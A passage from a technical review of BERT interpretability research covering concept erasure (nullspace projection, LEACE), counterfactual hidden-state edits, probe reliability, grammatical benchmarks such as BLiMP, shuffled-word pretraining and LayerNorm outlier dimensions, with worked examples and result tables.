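Lasri and colleagues also swapped the directions, removing those learned from nouns at the hidden verb and those learned from verbs at the subject. Neither removal affected accuracy, so BERT represents number differently for the two word classes. The swap is also a useful control, because general damage to the vectors would have reduced accuracy in both cases.

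To trace how the information reaches the verb, they blocked attention over ranges of layers. Performance fell by about 10 percentage points when the verb's position couldn't attend to the subject, and by up to 40 when no token could, so much of the information must pass through other words. An attention map that shows little attention from verb to subject is therefore poor evidence that BERT ignores the subject.

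### Editing instead of deleting

Deleting information can show that a model needs it, but changing it can also test whether the model uses it correctly. For example, in *The skater that the officers love is happy*, the verb *is* lies outside the relative clause *that the officers love* and has to agree with *skater*. If an edit made BERT's hidden state at the verb wrongly indicate a position inside the clause, the model should favour *are*, to agree with *officers*.

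Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, created such hidden states with a method called AlterRep. They used nullspace projection to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside, and then changed the hidden state along these directions:

h′ = h_N + α Σ_w s_w h_w

Here h_w is the part of the hidden state along direction *w*, and h_N is what remains after removing all eight parts. The sign s_w is 1 if the part already points to the desired side and −1 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the edit. For example, with the single direction (1, 0), the vector (3, 2) splits into the part (3, 0) and the remainder (0, 2). Deleting the part leaves (0, 2), while reversing it gives (−3, 2). Reversing it with α = 4, the value in the main experiments, gives (−12, 2).

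The sentences used to find the directions had only past-tense verbs, which mostly have the same form in the singular and the plural, so the edit was unlikely to change grammatical number directly. Ravfogel and colleagues predicted more errors after an edit towards "inside" and fewer after an edit towards "outside". They expected no change if both nouns had the same number or the sentence had no relative clause.

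In BERT-base, editing towards "inside" raised the average probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase at layer 7. Editing towards "outside" lowered that probability by at most 2 points, from a starting average of about 8%. The reduction reached 16 points in sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, and there was no significant change in the others. Edits along random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

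The predicted effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8, although probes could identify relative clauses in every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's representation of these clauses is partly abstract.

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) edited whole parse trees. Their test sentences had two possible structures, as in *The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling*. *Were* means that the woman saw both of them falling, while *was* makes the sentence two separate statements, that the woman saw the boy and that the dog was falling. The researchers adjusted the hidden states at one layer of BERT-large by gradient descent until a structural probe recovered the tree for one of these readings, then ran the remaining layers. The tree for the plural reading should make plural verbs more likely,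 and the other tree should do the same for singular verbs.

Edits made with distance probes had this effect, most clearly with a three-layer non-linear probe. Edits toward that probe's plural tree significantly raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14 and some other layers. Edits made with the depth probe had no consistent effect. The distance probe results are direct evidence that BERT uses something like the tree distances that structural probes recover.

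The same edits hardly changed the answers of a BERT fine-tuned for question answering, although probes could recover trees from it just as well. When asked who was desperate in *The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge*, the model gave much the same answer whichever tree the edit favored. It may have stopped using this information, but the failure of one method can't prove that.

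Gradient descent can alter any number in the hidden state, and Tucker and colleagues acknowledged that their method resembles adversarial attacks, which find small changes to an input that make a network fail. They replied that both target trees were valid readings of the sentence. The failure of the depth probe also supports their method, because it shows that satisfying a probe isn't enough to change the prediction. But the 2024 paper *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* warns that more powerful edits may cause more unintended changes, which makes their effects harder to attribute to the intended property.

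### What a deletion damages and what it leaves behind

Nullspace projection works as intended only if the classifier's direction represents the property alone. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that the direction often doesn't. Suppose a hidden state's first coordinate represents the property, and a model's answer depends only on whether the second coordinate is positive. Deleting the property's direction, (1, 0), from the hidden state (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), so the answer stays the same.

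If the two features tend to occur together in the training data, the classifier may instead learn the slanted direction (1, 1). Deleting that direction turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which reverses the model's answer. But (−3, 1), which differs only in the property, becomes (−2, 2), and the model's answer stays the same. After the deletion, the model's answers therefore depend on a property it had not used before. Kumar and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for a perfect classifier.

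They confirmed the problem on a RoBERTa model that had learned to detect contradictions between sentences. Negation words such as *never* are common in contradictions, so they trained the model on examples that were all alike in whether they contained negation, which gave it no reason to rely on negation. They then deleted information about negation from its hidden states. Accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the deletion. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the model used negation.

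Removing random directions doesn't rule out this error, since random directions rarely coincide with a correlated feature. The swapped directions used by Lasri and colleagues are a better check, as are the sentences in which Ravfogel and colleagues predicted no change. Repeated projection also shrinks the vectors, so later layers may receive hidden states unlike any they receive in normal use. Multiplying part of a hidden state by −4 may also produce such unusual states, although AlterRep gave similar results at other strengths.

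Linear deletion can also remove too little. In the original tests of nullspace projection, a linear classifier at first identified the gender bias of GloVe vectors with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of projection, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small non-linear network still reached 85.0%. BERT's layers are also non-linear, so they might use what is left. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers may have used non-linear traces or recovered the part of speech from the word itself. If a deletion has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

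*Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes using the gradients of a non-linear classifier to remove such traces. But probably no method can guarantee that every possible classifier will fail to recover the property, because a hidden state could in principle contain it in encrypted form.

### Deleting as little as possible

For linear classifiers, a guarantee is possible. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a class is its score for the class's average vector, so equal averages leave it nothing to distinguish the classes by. Their method, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by mean squared distance:

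r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

The formula doesn't require training a series of classifiers. It subtracts the overall mean μ and applies a matrix W that rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction. The projection P keeps only the directions correlated with the property. W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

In a test on BERT-base with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always choosing the most common tag. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where the information matters. LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, while nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6.

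A simpler method, mean projection, removes the direction between the average of one class and the average of the others. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the other relations between words less.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the original BERT experiments with all three methods. The table shows the percentage of visible words that BERT predicted correctly after each deletion. Before any deletion, it was 94.1%.

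| What the researchers removed | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, by nullspace projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Equally many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Equally many random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Equally many random directions | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

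With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage. The new results therefore support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are much smaller. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech caused a 32-point drop in the original experiment and a 4-point drop with LEACE. Nullspace projection nevertheless remains popular, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 125 papers since 2024 that cited it without mentioning either alternative.

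Deleting the same number of random directions may still be too weak a control, because they can account for less of the variation in the hidden states than the property's directions do. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses random deletions matched in energy, the squared size of what they remove. Erasing negation from layer 11 of BERT-base with LEACE reduced the distance between closely matched sentences by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control. The erasures passed 8 of 11 tests of whether their effects were specific to the intended concept.

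LEACE only partly resolves the problem that Kumar and colleagues raised. It avoids unnecessary damage, but any complete linear deletion has to change features that are correlated with the deleted property, even ones the model needs, because those features help a linear classifier predict the property.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE's guarantee also applies only to a dataset as a whole, not to groups within it. Suppose that plural nouns have a value of 1 on some coordinate and singular nouns −1, while plural verbs have −1 and singular verbs 1. If all four groups are the same size, the plural and singular averages are both 0, and LEACE would leave the coordinate unchanged. But anyone who knew which words were nouns could use it to tell perfectly which were singular and which were plural. This could happen in BERT, because Lasri and colleagues found that its first six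 layers represent number in roughly opposite directions for nouns and verbs.

### Measuring how well an intervention worked

An intervention should change the target property completely and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both with separate probes that played no part in making the change. Completeness is

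1 − δ(P, P*)

where P is the probe's prediction after the intervention, P* is the intended one, and δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a deletion, the intended prediction gives every value the same probability, and the formula includes a scaling factor. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, measures how little the predictions for other properties change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that changes nothing scores 0 despite its perfect selectivity.

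Suppose an edit should change a subject from singular to plural. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.9. If the predicted probability that another noun is plural moves from 0.8 to 0.6, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. Reliability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75), or about 0.82.

Canby and colleagues used subject–verb agreement to test six methods of editing BERT's representations. Each method was meant to alter information about the subject's number without altering information about the number of a distracting noun just before the verb. No method was reliable in every layer. Non-linear edits did best in the early and middle layers, and linear edits did best in the later ones. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's predictions more, as expected if the model uses the subject's number.

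Edits were more complete and more reliable than deletions in every layer. Canby and colleagues therefore argued that the criticism by Kumar and colleagues applies mainly to deletion, not to interventions in general. However, the probes that judged the results were trained only on unaltered hidden states, so they might be inaccurate on unusual ones. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama and Pythia models and also trains its judging probes only on unaltered states. The BERT comparison tested two deletion methods, nullspace projection and RLACE, which finds the directions to remove by optimisation. It did not test LEACE, a later method that alters the hidden states less, so it leaves open whether a smaller deletion would be as reliable as an edit.

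## Whether probe scores match the model's grammatical behaviour

Researchers can also test whether BERT's predictions are grammatical, without changing its hidden states. If a probe measures the syntax a model uses, models with high probe scores should do well on these tests. Experiments with shuffled training text and a comparison of 32 models both suggest that such models often don't do well.

### Predicting a hidden verb

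Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted agreement tests that other researchers had written for left-to-right models. In *the game that the guard hates is bad*, Goldberg replaced *is* with the mask symbol and checked whether BERT gave *is* a higher probability than *are*. This method trains no probe, so the result depends only on BERT's own predictions.

On Wikipedia sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues, BERT-base chose the right verb form 97% of the time, whether there were one or four attractors between the subject and the verb. On a similar test with four attractors, the classifiers that Jawahar and colleagues trained on BERT-base's hidden states did no better than guessing. A probe can therefore score poorly even when the model uses the information being tested.

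BERT-base still scored 83% on 383 sentences in which random words of the same grammatical form replaced the content words. Goldberg also tested BERT on sentences that Marvin and Linzen had constructed by hand. On those like the one about the guard, BERT-base scored 89%, compared with 85% for people and 50% for an LSTM. These comparisons are rough because BERT also sees the words after the verb, and Goldberg had to drop verbs that its tokenizer splits into pieces. BERT-base beat BERT-large on many of the tests, although BERT-large had the higher structural probe score.

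Goldberg concluded that BERT generalises about syntax, but meaning also affects how well it handles agreement. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT-base with human volunteers on sensible and nonsensical sentences. BERT and the volunteers both made more agreement errors on the nonsensical sentences, especially when an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject) came before the verb, and the increase was larger for BERT.

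### Scoring whole sentences

Some grammatical contrasts don't come down to the form of one verb, so researchers need a score for the whole sentence. A left-to-right model provides one directly, as the sum of the log probabilities of each word given the words before it. BERT has no equivalent because it predicts each word from both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) instead. They masked each token in turn and added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the missing tokens:

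PLL(W) = Σ_t log P(w_t | all the other tokens in W)

The table works through one minimal pair with invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Masked word | Probability in *The cats annoy Tim* | Log | Probability in *The cats annoys Tim* | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| cats | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
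| Tim | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| PLL | | −16.12 | | −21.65 |

The first sentence has the higher score, so the model gets this pair right. The error in the second sentence lowers its score twice, because *annoys* is unlikely after *cats* and *cats* is unlikely before *annoys*.

A PLL measures how well the words of a sentence fit together, not how probable the sentence is. Salazar and colleagues illustrated this with *San Francisco*. GPT-2 gave it a log probability of −8.7, mostly because *San* is an unlikely first word. RoBERTa gave it a PLL of −1.0, since each word is easy to guess from the other.

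The same property inflates the scores of rare words. BERT's tokenizer splits *souvenir* into *so*, *##uven* and *##ir*, and any one of these pieces is easy to guess from the other two, even when the word itself is surprising in the sentence. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) corrected this by masking the later pieces of a word along with the piece to be predicted.

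### A benchmark of 67,000 pairs

Researchers mostly apply these scores to BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built from templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. Twenty people judged each pair in a sample. The majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals agreed with it 88.6% of the time.

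Warstadt and colleagues tested GPT-2 but not BERT. Salazar and colleagues added BERT, using pseudo-log-likelihoods (PLLs). The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the phenomena.

| Acceptable sentence | Unacceptable sentence | GPT-2 | BERT-large | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 99.6 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
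| The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 77.0 | 84.9 |
| No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 71.3 | 72.8 | 86.6 |
| All 12 phenomena | | 81.5 | 84.8 | 88.6 |

BERT matches people on agreement but scores well below them on the last two contrasts. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. With the corrected scoring, Kauf and Ivanova measured 84.7% for BERT-base, 85.0% for BERT-large and 87.5% for RoBERTa-large. By 2025, high scores were common among openly available models.

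*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP because its templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged some odd sentences, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*, but argued that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so any difference in score still comes from the grammar. This argument addresses plausibility but not variety, since a model could do well on a few sentence patterns and fail on others.

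### Who did what, and what is not the case

A model can also produce grammatical sentences while ignoring what their structure means. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested this with sentences from experiments on human language processing. In one test, BERT had to complete *the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had* and a version with the roles reversed, *which waitress the customer had*. The word *served* suits only the first.

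BERT-large gave the suitable verb a higher probability in the correct sentence than in the reversed one 86.4% of the time, and BERT-base 75.0% of the time. But the differences were often tiny, and when Ettinger counted only those above 0.01, the figures fell to 43.2% and 31.8%. People's answers differed by 0.233 on average. Probes can recover semantic roles from BERT's hidden states, yet in many of these sentences the roles barely affected BERT's verb predictions. Ettinger suggested that BERT can distinguish the two word orders but has too little information about typical events or about what the roles imply.

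The results for negation were even clearer. Both sizes of BERT preferred the true completion in every affirmative sentence, such as *bird* over *tree* after *A robin is a*. They still preferred *bird* after *A robin is not a*, and they chose the false completion in every negative sentence. A test of grammar would miss this failure because both completions are grammatical. BERT did much better on a small set of more natural sentences. It usually distinguished *Most smokers find that quitting is very difficult* from the version with *isn't*, perhaps because such statements are more common in its training text. All these test sets are small, and the one with the robin sentences covers only 18 nouns.

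### Training on shuffled sentences

If BERT's success depended on syntax, a model trained on text without normal word order should perform badly. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-base models from scratch on sentences with shuffled words, in some versions keeping groups of up to four neighbouring words together. As a control, they trained a model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which also removes information about which words occur in the same sentence.

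They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary text and trained dependency probes on its frozen hidden states. The probe scores in the table are unlabelled attachment scores on the Penn Treebank. The agreement test uses the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, balanced so that guessing gives 50%. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

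| Training text | MNLI | PAWS | Linear probe | Larger probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 86.1 | 94.5 | 66.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Groups of four kept together | 83.8 | 94.3 | 66.5 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6 | 89.7 | 57.2 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random | 71.9 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 80.1 | 65.4 |

Shuffling single words in the pretraining text lowered scores by an average of only 3.3 points across the tasks measured by accuracy. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining succeeds largely because the model learns which words tend to occur together, rather than because it rediscovers a classical language-processing pipeline. But the fine-tuning text had normal word order, so the models could still learn some order at that stage. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text too, accuracy dropped noticeably on most tasks but hardly at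 all on two.

In the model in the table's second row, the linear probe found the same share of links as in the normal model, but the model's agreement accuracy was 24 points lower. Someone who saw only the probe scores would have judged the two models equally good at syntax. In the last row, the larger probe scored 80.1 on a model that had never been trained on sentences, so the probe must have learned much of the task from its own training.

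Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text kept some information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a word such as *flightless* stayed together and in order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions belong together. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. Even shuffling after the split preserved some information about order, because some words are typical of short sentences, as *thank* is in *thank you*.

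To test for such traces of word order, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a linear classifier on hidden states to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 65% to 72% of the time for the model trained on shuffled single words and about 81% of the time for the normal model. It did little better than guessing for a model without position vectors.

They also found that shuffling does more damage on some tasks. One such task is to work out who *he* is in *Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him*, which depends on knowing who did the explaining. On WinoGrande, a large collection of such puzzles, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Across six tasks that rely more on context, including WinoGrande, accuracy fell by an average of 8.1 points.

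The reply by Ravishankar and colleagues also helps to explain the probe scores. They found that the shuffling affected links between neighbouring words least. These links make up almost half of a treebank, so a probe can score well on average with a model that has learned only local order. Agreement across several nouns requires the longer links, which add little to the average.

### One trained model or many

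Random differences between training runs complicate all these comparisons. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are acceptable, the normal model of Sinha and colleagues had an average correlation of 52 with the human labels (100 is perfect) and a standard deviation of 21 across runs. Most studies of BERT can't detect such variation because they use the single model of each size that Google released.

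In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On most standard tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new models. But it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD. Small differences in the training setup may also have contributed to these gaps.

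Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about one trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. To test claims about the procedure, they recommend repeatedly drawing random samples of both the models and the test examples to see how much a result varies. They suggest this method for questions such as whether BERT encodes syntax. A probe score from the released model alone doesn't show what another training run would have learned.

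### Comparing 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, by Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of probe scores with behaviour. Manning, who helped invent the structural probe, is a co-author. The team tested 32 openly available models with up to 8 billion parameters: 21 decoders, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoders. The encoders include RoBERTa but not BERT.

Researchers trained three syntactic probes on each model, using the Penn Treebank. The structural probe and its orthogonal version predict distances between words in the parse tree, and the third probe predicts which word each word depends on. The researchers applied each probe to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP and measured how many links between words it found. If syntactic information in the hidden states explains grammatical behaviour, models whose probes find more links should be more accurate on BLiMP's sentence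 pairs.

A correlation could also arise because some models simply have better hidden states, which would raise both scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe that has to predict the distances between the GloVe vectors of words with the same part of speech. This task depends on the quality of the hidden states but not on the structure of the sentence. Their full regression is

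BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (syntactic probe score) + β₂ × (control probe score)

and they also fitted it without the last term. Across all of BLiMP, the results for the syntactic probes alone were:

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

The first slope means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher would be about 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. The p-value is too high to rule out that the true slope is zero, and the probe explains only about 5% of the differences between models. The slope falls to 0.109 when the control probe is included.

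Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis for 13 phenomena, correcting for the number of tests. Only anaphor agreement, the contrast between *themselves* and *herself*, showed a significant relation, with a p-value of 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for the orthogonal one. The head-word probe showed no relation. For subject–verb agreement, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative and far from significant, even though this kind of agreement seems to depend directly on syntax.

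They distrust this exception because the control probe produced a similar one. That probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms such as *broke* and *broken* (p = 0.009), although it had learned nothing about syntax. With so many combinations of probe and phenomenon, an isolated correlation is weak evidence. The anaphor result remains significant when the regression includes the control probe, so it may be real. But the orthogonal probe provides little independent confirmation, because it is a variant of the structural probe and its scores are very similar.

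Probe scores averaged over whole trees might hide a relation to grammatical behaviour that depends on one link. In *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina*, a model has to connect *aggravate* with *prints* to reject *aggravates*. Agarwal and colleagues identified the decisive link in four difficult sets of pairs, two on agreement and two on questions and similar constructions. They counted a match when the probe found the link and the model got the pair right, or when the probe missed the link and the model got the pair wrong. In three of the four sets, the results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. If the probe and the model each succeeded half the time and their errors were unrelated, their results would match 50% of the time.

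They also compared complete trees within each model. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose trees were significantly better for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

These failures may come partly from the probe. *Vase* comes between the subject and the verb, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that one intervening noun is often enough to make a probe produce the wrong tree. The model could represent the subject-verb link in a way the probe can't read. That would still be a problem for anyone who uses probe scores to judge a model's grammar, but it wouldn't mean the model lacks the link or ignores it.

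With only 32 models, the regression gives an imprecise result. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the first slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, so a moderate relation is still possible. Most of the models do well on BLiMP, which leaves less variation to explain, and they differ in size, training data and design. Encoders are scored with PLLs and decoders with true log probabilities, which may add further noise.

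A comparison between models also can't show how any one of them works. All 32 models could use tree-like distances but differ on BLiMP for other reasons, such as how well they handle rare words. Interventions test more directly whether a model uses the information, but Agarwal and colleagues made none. When Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's hidden states to fit a different parse tree, its verb predictions changed accordingly. That result is compatible with the regression, because a model can use the information a probe detects even if the probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the model uses it.

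## A few dimensions with extreme values and what happens when they are removed

A few single coordinates of BERT's hidden states matter because their values lie far from the rest, although probes and interventions mostly work with directions that combine many coordinates. These outlier dimensions have the same indices in layer after layer and stand out for nearly every token. BERT-base has two of them among its 768 coordinates. Setting both to zero in every layer badly damages its word predictions, while doing the same to two random coordinates has almost no effect. Researchers disagree about why training produces these outliers, and have attributed them to token position, word frequency, or attention heads that have no update to make.

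### How LayerNorm makes a coordinate stand out

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for outliers in the weights of LayerNorm, the last step of every BERT layer. LayerNorm turns each coordinate's standardised value z into γz + β, using that coordinate's scale γ and bias β for every token. The table shows what an unusual scale or bias does, using the weights they reported for layer 11 of uncased BERT-base, which ignores capital letters.

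| Coordinate | Scale | Bias | Output if z = −3 | Output if z = 0 | Output if z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 768 | 0.817 | −0.040 | −2.49 | −0.04 | 2.41 |
| 308 | 1.671 | −0.667 | −5.68 | −0.67 | 4.35 |
| 381 | 0.185 | 1.234 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

Coordinate 308 varies about twice as much as a typical coordinate. Coordinate 381 hardly varies, but its bias keeps it positive for all three inputs. The scale of coordinate 381 is below average in all 12 layers, so a dimension can be an outlier without having a large scale.

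To detect outliers, Kovaleva and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scales and of the biases in each layer. They selected coordinates whose scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers. In layer 11, the scale of coordinate 308 is almost 14 standard deviations above the mean, and the bias of coordinate 381 is almost 19 above. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. For BERT-large they required only a third of the layers, and for RoBERTa only two standard deviations.

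In the uncased BERT-base, this method identified dimensions 308 and 381. On Wikipedia text, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in these dimensions. In a sample passage, dimension 308 stood out in most layers and dimension 381 mainly in layers 7 to 10.

### Switching off two coordinates

Kovaleva and colleagues switched off a coordinate by setting its scale and bias to zero in every layer, so its output is 0 for every token. In BERT-base, this changes 24 of the 110 million weights for one coordinate and 48 for both. The table gives the loss on masked words in Wikipedia text. The figures for random coordinates are averages over 1,000 draws.

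| Model | Coordinates switched off | Full model | Random coordinates off | Outliers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

A loss of 2.30 means BERT typically gives the right word piece a probability of about 10%, and a loss of 4.53 means about 1%. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, RoBERTa without its outliers completed "comedy, [masked], and horror" with *dinner*, where the original had *action*. It also changed many of the unmasked words.

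The damage extends to fine-tuned models. The next table shows how many points BERT-base gained or lost on four tasks when the researchers switched off coordinates after fine-tuning. In STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and in SST-2 it judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive.

| Task | Full model | 308 off | 381 off | Both off | Two random coordinates off |
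|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.1 | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 |
| CoLA | 56.8 | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −0.5 |
| STS-B | 88.8 | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 |
| SST-2 | 92.5 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 |

Switching off both coordinates lowers performance on SST-2 by about five times the sum of the drops from switching off each one alone. This suggests that each can partly make up for the loss of the other.

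*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Average accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, close to the original result. The STS-B score fell from 89.0 to 35.7, but with a standard deviation of 15.3 across runs, so the exact size of that drop is unreliable.

Kovaleva and colleagues found that BERT mostly recovers if it is fine-tuned after the coordinates are removed, scoring only 0.7 to 2.9 points below the full model. The tasks therefore don't require these coordinates, but the rest of the trained network has come to depend on them. Even a BERT with random weights can learn these tasks fairly well from fine-tuning, which makes the recovery less surprising.

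Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether large LayerNorm weights matter wherever they occur. Disabling the 24 largest scales in BERT-base, along with their matching biases, raised the loss only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases, along with their matching scales, raised it to 3.42, while disabling the two outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, raised it to 4.53. They concluded that the effect depends on both magnitude and a consistent position across layers. The comparison probably understates the role of position, because some of the largest biases belong to the two outlier dimensions.

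Switching off the outliers in only the first layer or only the last had little effect, and the damage grew as more layers lost them. Consistent with this, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, let BERT process each text normally and set its most extreme coordinate to zero only in the output vectors. A linear classifier trained on these vectors classified film reviews almost as accurately as before (85.4% against 85.9%). The extreme values are therefore necessary for the computation in BERT's later layers, but not for a classifier that uses only the output vectors.

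Deletion experiments are hard to interpret because removing a dimension can disrupt the model's processing of all information. Removing dimensions 308 and 381, for example, harms judgments of grammar, similarity and sentiment alike, so the damage is weak evidence of what information they hold.

### Position vectors as a source

Luo and colleagues found outliers by examining hidden states instead of LayerNorm weights. They ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base, which gave 3.68 million vectors. Coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of them. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%.

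They traced these coordinates to the position vectors in the model's input. In BERT, the vector for the first position, which always belongs to CLS, has its minimum at coordinate 557, and no other position vector has an outlier there. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 is the largest in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth position onwards.

Luo and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict a token's position from its hidden state. They measured each coordinate's contribution as |w_i v_i|, the absolute value of the coordinate's probe weight times its value. Coordinate 557 contributed the most in every layer of BERT. However, coordinates with large values tend to score higher on this measure, so a high contribution from an outlier is weak evidence that it encodes position.

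The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained two RoBERTa models from scratch, one with position vectors and one without. Only the model with position vectors developed an outlier. But the model without them also learned little about language. Its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other model. It could not distinguish one word order from another, so it may have lacked outliers because it never learned to do whatever requires them.

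Only BERT's first position vector has the extreme value, yet the outlier appears at nearly every token. Luo and colleagues attribute the spread to LayerNorm, whose weights are the same for all tokens. This explanation is incomplete, because a shared scale only multiplies existing values. To make a coordinate extreme for tokens that didn't start that way, the network must use a bias, attention or the feed-forward step.

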